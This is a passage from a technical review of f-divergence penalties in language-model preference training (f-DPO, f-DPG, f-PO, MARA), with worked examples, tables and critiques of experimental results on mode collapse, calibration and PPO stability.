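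Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, sharpen the theorem. For a continuously differentiable f whose derivative has a limit at 0, the f-DPO loss follows from the penalised objective if and only if that limit is −∞. This means f need not be convex. In their nonconvex example, f(u) = ½(log u)², the link (log u)/u rises until u = e and then declines, so one link value can correspond to two ratios and the inverse formula fails. The loss still follows because its derivation needs only the first-order condition, which holds at any optimum that gives every response some probability.

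### What the loss leaves undetermined

The theorem assumes that one knows how often people prefer each response, but a real dataset often contains a single label for each pair. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) observes that an f-DPO loss can then reach its minimum on a pair by sending the rejected response's probability to zero, because f'(u) goes to −∞ at zero, which is the condition the theorem relies on. This happens whatever the reference policy is, and the preferred response can keep any positive probability. If labellers sometimes chose the other response, the loss on those labels would be unbounded, so the problem comes from finite data and not from the ideal target.

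The f-DPO loss also leaves open whether the penalty covers responses missing from the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss follows from an objective whose penalty counts only the responses in the dataset, and that this objective can have very different optima. With f(u) = u log u, if some unseen response has a reward at least as high as every response in the dataset, the optimum cuts the probability of each response in the dataset to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value. This is one explanation for why DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely.

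They conclude that a good generator should have its minimum at u = 1 or above. But a divergence does not have a unique generator. The function u log u − u + 1 gives the same KL divergence as u log u, because the average of u under the reference policy is always 1, and the same DPO loss, because the extra constant in f' cancels. Its minimum is at u = 1, so DPO meets the condition when written this way. The position of the minimum therefore cannot explain why one loss behaves better than another, and any advantage of (log u)/u must come from the shape of the link. The proof does show that the loss does not determine the total probability of the responses in the dataset.

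### How fast probability follows reward

Here s denotes (r − λ)/β. The table uses the standard generators, with ½(u − 1)² for chi-squared. W₀ is the Lambert function, where W₀(z) is the solution w of w·e^w = z.

| Penalty | Ratio u | As the reward rises | As the reward falls | u·f''(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | e^(s − 1) | exponential growth | exponential decay | 1 |
| Forward KL | −1/s, for s < 0 | infinite as s nears 0 | decays like 1/abs(s) | 1/u |
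| Jensen-Shannon | e^s/(2 − e^s), for s < log 2 | infinite as s nears log 2 | exponential decay | 1/(1 + u) |
| Chi-squared | 1 + s, or 0 if s < −1 | linear growth | exactly zero at s = −1 | u |
| Chi-squared + KL | W₀(e^s) | nearly linear growth | exponential decay | 1 + u |

Huang and colleagues consider rewards between 0 and R and a penalty of strength β. They show that under chi-squared plus KL, the ratio of the optimal policy's probability for a response to the reference model's is at most about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, whereas under reverse KL it can reach about exp(R/β). When R/β is 10, the first expression is 11 and the second is about 22,026.

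Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon put a ceiling on s, since f' never exceeds 0 for forward KL or log 2 for Jensen-Shannon. The penalty for increasing an already large ratio therefore becomes negligible. Latham and Moharrami show that λ must stay above the highest reward minus β times the ceiling, and that it takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to one, so no probability becomes infinite. The highest-reward response can then gain nearly all the probability that the other responses lose.

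The ceiling also limits the reward gap that f-DPO can represent by making the preferred response more likely. Under forward KL, the implied reward −β/u stays below zero however likely the response becomes. With β = 1, the policy can therefore represent a reward gap of 4 only if it cuts the worse response to less than a quarter of its reference probability.

The last column of the table measures how sensitive the ratio is to the reward. Differentiating f'(u) = s gives

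d log u / ds = 1/(u·f''(u)).

With λ held fixed, raising a ratio u by 1% therefore takes an increase in reward of about 0.01·β·u·f''(u). For reverse KL, this increase is the same at every ratio. For the others, β·u·f''(u) acts like a penalty strength that varies from response to response. When the policy already makes a response 100 times as likely as the reference policy does, chi-squared plus KL requires 101 times as large an increase as reverse KL, and forward KL requires one hundredth as large an increase as reverse KL. At a ratio of 0.01, forward KL requires 100 times as large an increase as reverse KL, while chi-squared alone requires only one hundredth as large an increase as reverse KL, which is why it lets probabilities fall to zero.

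The same quantity affects the training steps in f-DPO, because it is the rate at which a response's implied reward changes with the logarithm of its probability. Once a rejected response has fallen to 1% of its reference probability, that rate is 100β under forward KL and about β under Jensen-Shannon.

The reciprocal of this sensitivity, 1/(u·f''(u)), also appears in Wu and colleagues' analysis of how far an error in the estimated reward moves the policy. Their guarantee for learning from fresh comparisons contains a constant equal to the largest value of this reciprocal across responses and candidate rewards. The constant is 1 for reverse KL, below 1 for a mixture of chi-squared and KL, and at least 1 for forward KL. These constants belong to upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning is slower with forward KL.

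### One example under five penalties

The three responses in the earlier example have reference probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 4. The third could be the rare excellent answer that preference training is supposed to find, or a rare bad answer that the reward model overrates. Scaling each generator so that f''(1) = 1 makes the penalties comparable by giving them the same curvature where the policy equals the reference. This doubles the Jensen-Shannon generator and halves the one for chi-squared plus KL.

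| Penalty | Optimum for β = 1 | Optimum for β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | (0.783, 0.168, 0.049) | (0, 0.630, 0.370) |
| Chi-squared + KL | (0.754, 0.178, 0.068) | (6×10⁻⁷, 0.384, 0.616) |
| Reverse KL | (0.532, 0.145, 0.323) | (4×10⁻¹⁶, 8×10⁻¹³, ≈1) |
| Forward KL | (0.224, 0.030, 0.746) | (0.022, 0.003, 0.975) |
| Jensen-Shannon | (0.139, 0.025, 0.836) | (2×10⁻⁹, 3×10⁻⁸, ≈1) |

With β = 1, the third response's probability ranges from 4.9% under the chi-squared penalty to 83.6% under Jensen-Shannon, or 4.9 to 84 times its probability under the reference policy. The rewards, the reference policy and the nominal penalty strength are the same in every case.

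Forward KL's 74.6% for a single response may be surprising, given its reputation for preserving variety. The ratios are 1/(λ − r), so λ has to exceed 4, and the probabilities sum to one when λ is about 4.0134. The third ratio is then 1/0.0134, or about 75, while the first is 1/4.0134, or about 0.25. Forward KL therefore does very little to stop a rare response from becoming common. It does protect the responses that the reference policy favours, in that their probabilities decay slowly. With β = 0.1 the first response still has 2.2%, whereas reverse KL has all but eliminated it.

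Jensen-Shannon gives the third response even more probability than forward KL, because both penalties change little when the ratio of policy to reference probability is high, and Jensen-Shannon lets the other two responses fall further. Its optimum here lies outside the range between the forward and reverse KL optima, although it is often described as a compromise between the two.

The penalties differ most when two rare responses have nearly equal rewards. If the third response is split into two, each with a reference probability of 0.005, with rewards of 4 and 4.1, labellers would prefer the higher-reward one only 52.5% of the time. With β = 1, that response is 1.02 times as likely as the other under chi-squared, 1.1 times under reverse KL, about 9 times under Jensen-Shannon and about 15 times under forward KL. A reward model that scored the two the wrong way round, by a margin too small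 for anyone to notice, would reverse those odds.

Changing the penalty has the same effect on the target policy as keeping the ordinary KL penalty and changing the rewards. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the conversion, which replaces each reward r with β log((f')⁻¹((r − λ)/β)), plus a constant. For chi-squared, the conversion takes a logarithm of the reward, which compresses large differences. In the example with β = 1, the other two responses' rewards relative to the first change from 1 and 4 to 0.77 and 1.72. Forward KL changes the same differences to 0.29 and 5.70, shrinking the smaller one and stretching the larger one.

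So choosing an f-divergence penalty amounts to choosing a function to apply to the reward before ordinary RLHF. However, this function cannot be fixed in advance, because it contains λ, which depends on the reference policy and on the rewards of all the other responses to the prompt.

### When the penalties agree

If all the reward differences are small compared with β, the ratios stay near 1 and only the curvature of f at that point matters. Expanding the link gives f'(u) ≈ f'(1) + f''(1)·(u − 1). With f''(1) = 1, and r̄ for the average reward under the reference policy, every penalty then has approximately the same optimum:

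u(y) ≈ 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β.

Wu and colleagues use the same kind of linear approximation to study errors in the reward. For chi-squared, the formula is exact until a probability reaches zero. If the three rewards were 0, 0.01 and 0.04, with β = 1, all five penalties would raise the third response's probability from 1% to about 1.04%.

Developers rarely work in this regime. Slocum and colleagues describe β between 0.01 and 0.1 as typical. At those values, a reward difference of 1 is 10 to 100 times as large as β, so the choice of penalty substantially affects the policy that training aims at.

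### Equal β does not mean equal strictness

The optima differ greatly at β = 1, and adjusting β to match the probability of one response does not match the rest, because the curves have different shapes. At β = 1, chi-squared gives the third response 4.9%. The β that gives it the same probability is about 2.4 for reverse KL, 3.7 for Jensen-Shannon and 4.7 for forward KL. But reverse KL with β = 2.4 gives the second response 12.5%, while chi-squared gives it 16.8%.

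The order of the penalties by strictness can also reverse. In the earlier example, people prefer A to B 60% of the time and the reference policy gives both equal probability. With β = 1 and the same scaling as before, the trained policy's probability of A is close to 60% under every penalty. With β = 0.1, it is 89% under forward KL, 95% under Jensen-Shannon, 98.3% under reverse KL, 99.8% under chi-squared plus KL and 100% under chi-squared.

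Chi-squared restrained the rare response most, but it is the first penalty to eliminate the minority's choice as β falls. It penalizes only large ratios heavily, and neither ratio can exceed 2 in this example. It does little to stop a ratio from falling to zero, and B disappears completely once β drops to about 0.2. Chi-squared is therefore stronger than KL at limiting responses that were rare under the reference policy, but not at preventing the loss of responses that were common.

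Of the two examples, the rare, overrated response matters more to someone worried about a flawed reward model, and the common responses that lose matter more to someone worried about preference collapse. Whole responses from a language model usually have minute probabilities, which leaves plenty of room for large ratios.

An experiment that compares divergences at a single β is hard to interpret. One penalty may perform better because of its shape or merely because it constrains the policy less at that β. A fair comparison would vary β for each penalty and compare the best policies, or compare policies at a matched level of reward.

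### Constraints and other kinds of penalty

The derivation extends to objectives with more than one reward. Latham and Moharrami consider a developer who maximises the expected reward of one group of users while guaranteeing another group a minimum. The two rewards could also measure safety and helpfulness. For a given multiplier ν ≥ 0 on the constraint, the rewards combine into r₁ + ν·r₂, and the optimal policy follows from the formula above with this sum in place of r. The developer must then search for the right ν. If the f-divergence can set probabilities to zero, however, the function being searched may have linear segments, so some of the guarantees that Latham and Moharrami prove for KL do not carry over automatically.

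Constraints that set a minimum reward depend on the reward's zero point, which the earlier algebra had removed. Adding 10 to every reward of the protected group changes none of its preferences, but it could turn a violated minimum into a satisfied one. Latham and Moharrami therefore require the developer to specify the zero point separately. Requiring a minimum improvement over the reference policy would avoid the problem, though this would not guarantee the same thing as a minimum reward.

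*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) extends the argument to Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence is defined by a strictly convex function ψ of the whole distribution, and it measures how far ψ(π) lies above the tangent to ψ at π_ref. KL is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence. The implied reward for a response becomes β times that response's component of the difference between the gradients of ψ at π and at π_ref. The normaliser is again the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels.

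The derivation includes a multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, but none for the constraint that each be non-negative. Like f-DPO, it therefore needs a penalty that keeps every probability in the optimal policy above zero. The squared Euclidean distance, one of the paper's examples, does not guarantee this. With half this distance as the penalty and β = 1, the optimal policy in the three-response example is (0, 0, 1), and the implied rewards no longer match the real ones.

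This penalty has another problem with language models, because its implied reward is β times the change in a response's probability, whereas f-divergences use the ratio of the new probability to the old. If training raises a long response's probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, the ratio is ten billion, but the difference, and therefore the implied reward, is still practically zero.

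## If the target is fixed, does it matter which divergence is used to approach it?

Suppose a developer wants to train a policy π to match a fixed target distribution p, such as the optimum π* of the usual KL penalty. If the model can represent p, every divergence in the earlier table has its minimum there. The choice of divergence can still affect the result for three reasons. The model may lack the capacity to represent p. Training also relies on random samples, which give a much noisier training signal for some divergences than for others. Finally, training stops after a limited number of steps, so the route it takes towards p can affect the final policy.

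A toy model shows the effect of limited capacity. It generates two-word city names but picks each word independently. The target gives "New York" 60%, "Los Angeles" 38%, and "New Angeles" and "Los York" 1% each. Forward KL, KL(p || π), is lowest when each word's frequency matches its frequency in the target, which is 61% for both "New" and "York". The model then produces New York 37% of the time, Los Angeles 15%, and a nonexistent city 48%. Reverse KL, KL(π || p), is lowest when the model produces New York 96% of the time, a nonexistent city 4%, and Los Angeles almost never.

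Language models generate each word based on the words before it, so they don't have this limitation. It is less clear to what extent they have similar ones.

### Divergence minimisation as reinforcement learning

Go and colleagues call their method f-DPG, after an older algorithm named distributional policy gradient. It can minimise any f-divergence from the policy to any target whose probabilities one can compute up to a constant factor. The derivation takes one line. Starting from D_f(π || p) = Σ p·f(π/p), the chain rule gives

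∇D_f(π || p) = Σ p·f'(π/p)·(∇π/p) = Σ f'(π/p)·∇π = E_π[f'(π/p)·∇log π],

where the last step uses ∇π = π·∇log π. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises an average reward E_π[r] by following the gradient E_π[r·∇log π]. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same procedure with −f'(π/p) in place of the reward. Go and colleagues call this quantity a pseudo-reward. It is high for responses that the policy produces too rarely and low for those it produces too often, and the training program recomputes it as the policy changes. The samples come from the policy, which is essential because there is usually no way to sample from the target directly.

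Adding a constant to the pseudo-reward leaves the gradient unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero under π. Each pseudo-reward in the table is therefore shifted to equal zero where the policy matches the target.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Policy gives 1/100 of the target probability | Policy gives 100 times the target probability | Target gives zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
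| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| Jensen-Shannon | log((1 + p/π)/2) | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | ½ or −½ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL gives huge rewards for responses the policy has missed and only mild penalties for bad ones. Reverse KL sets no limit on the penalty for excess probability. Under total variation, the reward depends only on whether a response is too rare or too common, so it resists outliers but jumps between ½ and −½ when the policy is already close to the target. Jensen-Shannon gives a smooth reward that grows only logarithmically for missed responses, and its penalty never exceeds log 2.

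With π* as the target, the reverse-KL pseudo-reward is r/β − log(π/π_ref) − log Z. The last term is constant for a given prompt, so the update is exactly the usual RLHF update and doesn't require Z. The other divergences do require Z, which f-DPG estimates by dividing the unnormalised target by the policy's probability and averaging over the policy's own samples.

Forward KL's large rewards make its updates uneven. Suppose the target gives responses A and B half the probability each, but the policy produces B only once in a thousand samples. Under forward KL, the pseudo-reward is 499 for B and about −0.5 for A. A batch of 258 samples, the size in most of Go and colleagues' experiments, contains no B 77% of the time, and every sample in it then has the same slightly negative reward. When a B does appear, its reward dwarfs the rewards for A. Reverse KL gives B a pseudo-reward of 6.2, which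 also pushes B's score in the right direction, but slowly. Forward KL raises the score about 70 times as fast on average, but in rare, large jumps.

### The f-DPG experiments

Go and colleagues compared these four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters). Some targets were defined by a reward. Others included only texts that passed a test, such as containing the word "amazing", or required a property of the whole distribution, such as mentioning women as often as men. They tuned the training settings on forward KL and reused them for the other divergences, which gave forward KL an advantage.

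The sentiment task used the standard RLHF target with β = 0.1 and the logarithm of a classifier's positivity score as the reward. Training with reverse KL gave by far the lowest reverse KL but did not reduce the other three divergences. Its texts were the most positive, most fluent and least varied. The other three objectives reduced all four divergences, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall.

Some tasks required the model to include a given word, ranging from "amazing", which the original model used in about one text in a thousand, to "Wikileaks", which it used in about eight per million. Forward KL came last on these tasks, even when forward KL was the measure of success. The trained models included the word 45% of the time with forward KL and 66% with Jensen-Shannon. In an experiment on how favourably the model wrote about Muslims, total variation was the weak method. The model started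 close to its target, where total variation's reward, which flips between ½ and −½, is noisiest.

Across the tasks, the method trained to minimise a given objective often did not score best on it. Usually one or two methods won on every measure. Limited capacity cannot explain this. Among all the policies that a given model can represent, the one that minimises forward KL has, by definition, the lowest forward KL. If another method reaches a lower value, the forward-KL run did not reach its minimum, so the cause must be noise or the path that optimisation took.

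An ablation (an experiment that isolates one factor) supports the same conclusion. Go and colleagues took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it back towards the original GPT-2. The two have the same architecture, so the model could certainly represent the target. Forward KL still lagged well behind, and the model's total variation distance from the target even rose. With reverse KL, the model first lost much of its variety, then recovered it and converged on the target. In a separate test, larger batches reduced forward KL's noise but did not close the gap.

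On the sentiment task, the ranking of the divergences stayed broadly the same as the model grew to 1.5 billion parameters. Go and colleagues expect it to hold for larger models. That is a long extrapolation from models that are tiny by current standards, but the explanation about noise does not depend on model size. Their recommendation of Jensen-Shannon as a default for fitting a fixed target seems reasonable on this evidence.

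### Fitting the target from preference pairs

f-DPG needs fresh samples from the policy throughout training. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, adapt the idea to a fixed dataset. Unlike f-DPO, which changes the penalty, f-PO keeps π* as its target.

The f-PO loss uses K responses to a prompt, drawn from the reference policy. Each has a reward r and an implied reward g = β log(π/π_ref). A softmax over the K rewards gives one distribution over the responses, and a softmax over the K implied rewards gives another. The loss is an f-divergence between these two distributions. Normalising over K responses avoids a sum over all responses, which would be impossible to compute, and Han and colleagues prove that the loss approaches a divergence between the full distributions as K grows. That divergence is zero exactly when π = π*.

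Most datasets have only two responses per prompt and no numerical rewards. f-PO then takes the label as the target distribution, giving the preferred response 1 − ε and the rejected one ε, where ε is a small smoothing constant. With Δ = g(y_w) − g(y_l), the loss for a pair is

(1 − ε)·f(σ(Δ)/(1 − ε)) + ε·f(σ(−Δ)/ε).

Forward KL, with f(u) = −log u, gives the DPO loss, −log σ(Δ), as ε goes to zero. Reverse KL, with f(u) = u log u, gives the loss of EXO, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2024. Han and colleagues use the names the other way round, so they describe DPO as minimising reverse KL and EXO as minimising forward KL.

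For one label, every divergence has its minimum at σ(Δ) = 1 − ε. But real labels conflict, and then the divergences no longer share a minimum. Let a fraction q of labellers prefer the first response of a pair. Averaging the forward-KL loss over their labels gives a minimum at almost exactly q, so a 60/40 split teaches the policy a 60% preference. Averaging the reverse-KL loss gives a minimum where the log-odds are

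(2q − 1)·log((1 − ε)/ε).

With ε = 0.001, the value in Han and colleagues' preference experiments, EXO turns a 60/40 split in the labels into 80/20, and 90/10 into 99.6/0.4. A smaller ε would sharpen both splits further. The theorem about a common target assumes that the rewards are known. When each raw label is a separate target, the best compromise between conflicting labels depends on the divergence, so EXO's optimal policy is sharper than DPO's.

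Han and colleagues first tested the losses on Pythia-2.8B, using Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the outputs with those of the supervised model. On summaries, DPO won 57% of comparisons, EXO 83% and f-PO 84%. On dialogue, the figures were 58%, 73% and 80.5%. The f-PO runs used an α-divergence, which in the paper's parameterisation ranges from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. The best value was 0.1, close to reverse KL. Each f-PO win rate comes from 100 prompts, so its standard error is around four points, and the one-point lead over EXO on summaries could easily be chance. The lead over DPO is far too large to be chance, though some of it may come from the sharpening of the labels, since comparing single answers does not penalise a sharper policy.

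The headline results come from larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 45.3% with f-PO and 40.3% with DPO. But the f-PO runs also used the implied reward of SimPO, a method that drops the reference policy, divides the log-probability of a response by its length, and requires the preferred response to win by a set margin. SimPO alone scored 44.7%, so most of the gain over DPO came from SimPO.

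This run used α = 0.99, close to α = 1, where the loss would be forward KL, which with this implied reward is SimPO's own loss. The best setting is thus at the opposite end of the family from the best setting on Pythia. The largest improvement over SimPO, from 23.4% to 28.2% on the Arena-Hard benchmark with the Llama-3-8B base model, also came at α = 0.99. Han and colleagues report the best result over a range of α and take SimPO's scores from its original paper, so tuning may account for part of the difference. The theorem that the loss leads to π* also no longer applies without the reference policy.

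### Does reverse KL seek one mode?

Reverse KL made the two-word city model concentrate on one mode (one cluster of likely responses), but it narrowed GPT-2's policy only temporarily when GPT-2 could represent its target. Such concentration is a common explanation for why preference-trained models lose variety, since RLHF minimises a reverse KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues locate the trouble in the target instead. If π* is itself concentrated on one kind of answer, a perfect fit by any divergence will be too. They work through a case with two good responses. The first has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy; the second has a reward of 1 but a log-probability of −5.95. Under the usual penalty, the two are equally likely in the target only if

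β = (1 − 0.75)/(−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.132.

A larger β favours the first and a smaller one favours the second. In their simulation, the preference flipped between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. When two correct answers have equal rewards, the target keeps their reference odds whatever the value of β. A forward-KL penalty also does not make the rarer answer the more likely one.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), edits the rewards. It takes every response y whose reward exceeds a threshold, picks the one most likely under the reference policy as an anchor z, and replaces the reward of each by

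r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Substituting this into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y). Rare good responses get a bonus that exactly offsets their low probability under π_ref, so all the good responses become equally likely.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, was rewarded for answering either "1" or "2". Across many values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, while many of the MARA runs gave both almost equally often. In a test on open-ended chat prompts, MARA with a forward-KL penalty produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. The standard errors were about 0.25.

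The experiment with "1" and "2" supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. Both answers had a reward of 1, so the target for the ordinary runs kept the original model's odds of one against the other. Most runs, but not all, collapsed onto "1", which the original model favoured. A run that ends up producing only "2" has moved away from its target, so something in training must also have caused collapse.

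### Fixed-target experiments

Several newer papers attribute collapse to the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO collapses because it minimises a reverse KL. The paper adds a loss that compares two distributions over each group of sampled solutions, one based on the rewards and the other on the policy's probabilities. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, such as finding short routes, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of a reference standard. But by the paper's own derivation, GRPO without an entropy bonus has a target concentrated entirely on the highest-reward solution, so minimising forward KL to that target would cause collapse as well. The added loss supplies a broader target and, for numerical stability, uses squared error, which is symmetric and so has no forward or reverse direction. The gain is therefore evidence for using a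 broader target, but only weak evidence about the direction of KL.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to reward maximisation itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's probability of the response, which leads to a policy that produces responses in proportion to their rewards. In f-DPG's terms, r/π is the forward-KL pseudo-reward for a target proportional to r, so this method, too, changes both the target and the divergence.

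*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026), which builds on f-DPG, provides a cleaner test by holding the target fixed and varying only the divergence. The task is to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. The target is the original model's distribution with all incorrect proofs removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions. For a reward of 1 or 0, the usual target π* approaches this distribution as β goes to zero. The divergences again come from an α-family, but α runs in the opposite direction to f-PO's, from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1.

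They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. Models trained with α near 1 were the most likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, with results similar to standard reinforcement learning. Models trained with low values of α solved the most problems within 256 attempts, and α = 0.25 was among the best. With α at 0.75 or above, models solved no more problems in 256 attempts than the original model did. The target was the same throughout, so these differences came from the choice of divergence.

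The reason lies in the pseudo-reward, which is (p/π)^(1−α) − 1 up to scaling, where p is the target probability and π is the policy's. If the policy gives a correct proof a hundredth of its target probability, the pseudo-reward at α = 0.999 is only 0.005, close to the zero it would be if the probabilities matched. Incorrect proofs get −1. Training therefore penalizes incorrect proofs but does little to restore neglected correct ones. At α = 0.25, the same neglected proof would get about 31. Kruszewski and colleagues cap the value at 10 because training with low α was unstable otherwise. The pseudo-reward is still zero where the policy matches the target, so the cap slows the return of missing proofs without changing the target.

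The comparison with GRPO is less controlled than the comparison between values of α, because the main GRPO run had no KL penalty. Without one, every mixture of correct proofs is equally optimal, so that run had no single target. A GRPO run with a penalty of β = 0.1 kept much more of the original model's coverage.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the target is sound and the divergence is to blame, which seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. They disagree partly about what kind of diversity is desirable. If one proof was a thousand times rarer than another before filtering, it is still a thousand times rarer in the filtered target. Kruszewski and colleagues count this as preserving diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure of diversity. They can both be right on the factual question, because no divergence will add variety that the target lacks, and the policy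 may still lack variety if training stops before it reaches a varied target.

It is unclear whether reverse KL fails on Lean because of the path training takes to the filtered target or because even a model of this size cannot represent that target. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training, but leave that experiment to future work. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α from the start, the path would more likely be the cause.

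*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents mode seeking as an advantage in image generation. It shows that Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for models that produce an image by removing noise step by step, approximately minimises a forward KL to the target. The paper replaces this with reverse KL, which leads to EXO's loss applied at each denoising step. Both divergences have the same optimum in theory, but the paper argues that a network of limited capacity does better to concentrate on the main mode than to try to cover the whole target and produce blurred compromises.

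Their method had the highest PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, for every base model and test set. That fits the argument and resembles EXO's advantage over DPO on text. But PickScore rates images one at a time, so a model could score well without ever producing some of the images people would also like.

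## What have experiments found when another divergence replaces the usual penalty?

To compare penalties, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with f-DPO on Anthropic's HH dialogue data. In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. Entropy and distinct-2 both measure diversity. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique in a sample of 25 responses per prompt.

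| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues read this as a trade-off between accuracy and diversity, which a developer can adjust by choosing the divergence.

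All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so the test probably used 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL beat Jensen-Shannon by one pair, and each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points. Forward KL's 54.3% is then hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. The forward-KL model may be diverse mainly because it learned little from the preferences.

How the divergences rank also depends on the test. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with GPT-4 as the judge, Jensen-Shannon did better than reverse KL, while forward KL did slightly worse than the α-divergences. The two results don't contradict each other, because ranking other people's responses and writing good ones are different skills.

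### The same loss for images

Sun, Xia and colleagues applied the f-DPO loss to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1-5 in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*. They scored images for 400 prompts with four automatic predictors of human judgement, and images from the model trained with Jensen-Shannon divergence ranked first on all four.

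The margins between divergences are small. On ImageReward, one of the four predictors, the model scored 0.173 before training, 0.551 with forward KL, 0.619 with reverse KL and 0.631 with Jensen-Shannon. The standard error of a difference is about 0.07 if the samples are treated as independent, because scores vary widely between prompts. Jensen-Shannon's clearest lead over reverse KL was on a predictor of visual appeal, where it scored 5.884 against 5.812, a difference of about two standard errors.

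The diversity results are mixed. Images from the model trained with Jensen-Shannon varied more than those from the reverse KL model on several pixel-based measures, but on a measure of content similarity they were the most alike of any trained model's. Sun and colleagues recommend Jensen-Shannon as the best compromise. It is a reasonable default, but these results only weakly support their recommendation.

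### The calibration bound

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% turn out to be right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two percentages. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any two policies π₁ and π₂,

ECE(π₁) − ECE(π₂) ≤ E[2√(2·KL(π₁ || π₂))],

ECE(π₁) − ECE(π₂) ≤ E[4√(2·JS(π₁, π₂))],

where the averages run over prompts and JS is the standard Jensen-Shannon divergence. So if the reference policy is well calibrated and training keeps the new policy very close to it, the new policy must be well calibrated too.

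Both bounds come from first showing that the change in ECE is at most four times the total variation distance, then limiting that distance. Pinsker's inequality limits it to √(KL/2), and a similar argument limits it to √(2·JS).

Suppose the right answer to a question is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the reference policy gives exactly those probabilities, so its calibration error is zero. If training moves the policy to 80% and 20%, the error becomes 0.2. The KL bound allows an error of 0.86 and the Jensen-Shannon bound allows 0.88, so both bounds hold but are loose.

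The theorem gives no reason to prefer either divergence. When two policies are close together, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of their KL divergence, and substituting KL/4 for JS in the Jensen-Shannon bound gives the KL bound. When the policies are further apart, neither bound is useful, because ECE can't exceed 1. The KL bound exceeds 1 once KL passes 0.125, and the Jensen-Shannon bound exceeds 1 once JS passes 0.031. Preference training typically moves the distribution over whole responses much further than that.

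The proof also measures the error separately for each prompt, which is stricter than the ordinary definition of ECE, under which the theorem can fail. Suppose a policy gives its favoured answer 70% on every prompt, and that answer is always right on half the prompts and right 40% of the time on the other half. The errors cancel and ECE is zero. If the policy's confidence shifts to 70.1% on one half and 69.9% on the other, the errors no longer cancel because the two groups have different confidence levels, and ECE jumps to about 0.3. In practice, people group similar confidence levels together, which usually hides this problem.

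Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B with β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Calibration error grew during training, and it grew less when β was larger. This agrees with the theorem, but one would expect the same of any penalty that keeps a model from changing.

### Why Jensen-Shannon made PPO unstable

Wang and colleagues also tried the new penalties in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic RLHF algorithm. Subtracting the penalty from the reward, as usual, worked for reverse KL, but training became unstable with Jensen-Shannon or forward KL.

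Their explanation is that occasional very large penalties make it very hard for PPO to learn its value function, which predicts future reward. Let t = π_ref/π, the inverse of the density ratio. The program subtracts β times −log t for reverse KL, t log t for forward KL, and t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2) for Jensen-Shannon. When the policy makes something 100 times rarer than the reference policy does, these three expressions equal −4.6, 461 and 64.

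There is a second problem, which the f-DPG derivation brings out. Write the penalty as an average E_π[h(t)]. Its gradient is

∇E_π[h(t)] = E_π[(h(t) − t·h'(t))·∇log π].

The first term arises because the policy determines which responses are sampled, and the second because t itself changes with the policy. Putting the penalty in the reward keeps only the first term.

Omitting the term has no effect on average for reverse KL, where it is a constant, but it reverses the direction of training for the other divergences. A response that is 100 times too rare under the policy should get a bonus of 99β with forward KL or 3.9β with Jensen-Shannon. Instead it gets a penalty of 461β or 64β, so training makes it even rarer. Even a perfect value function would not fix this.

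When Wang and colleagues moved the penalty out of the reward and into a separate loss term, PPO did better with Jensen-Shannon, forward KL and the α-divergences. f-DPO avoids the problem because it trains on a fixed dataset.

### When the code minimises a different divergence

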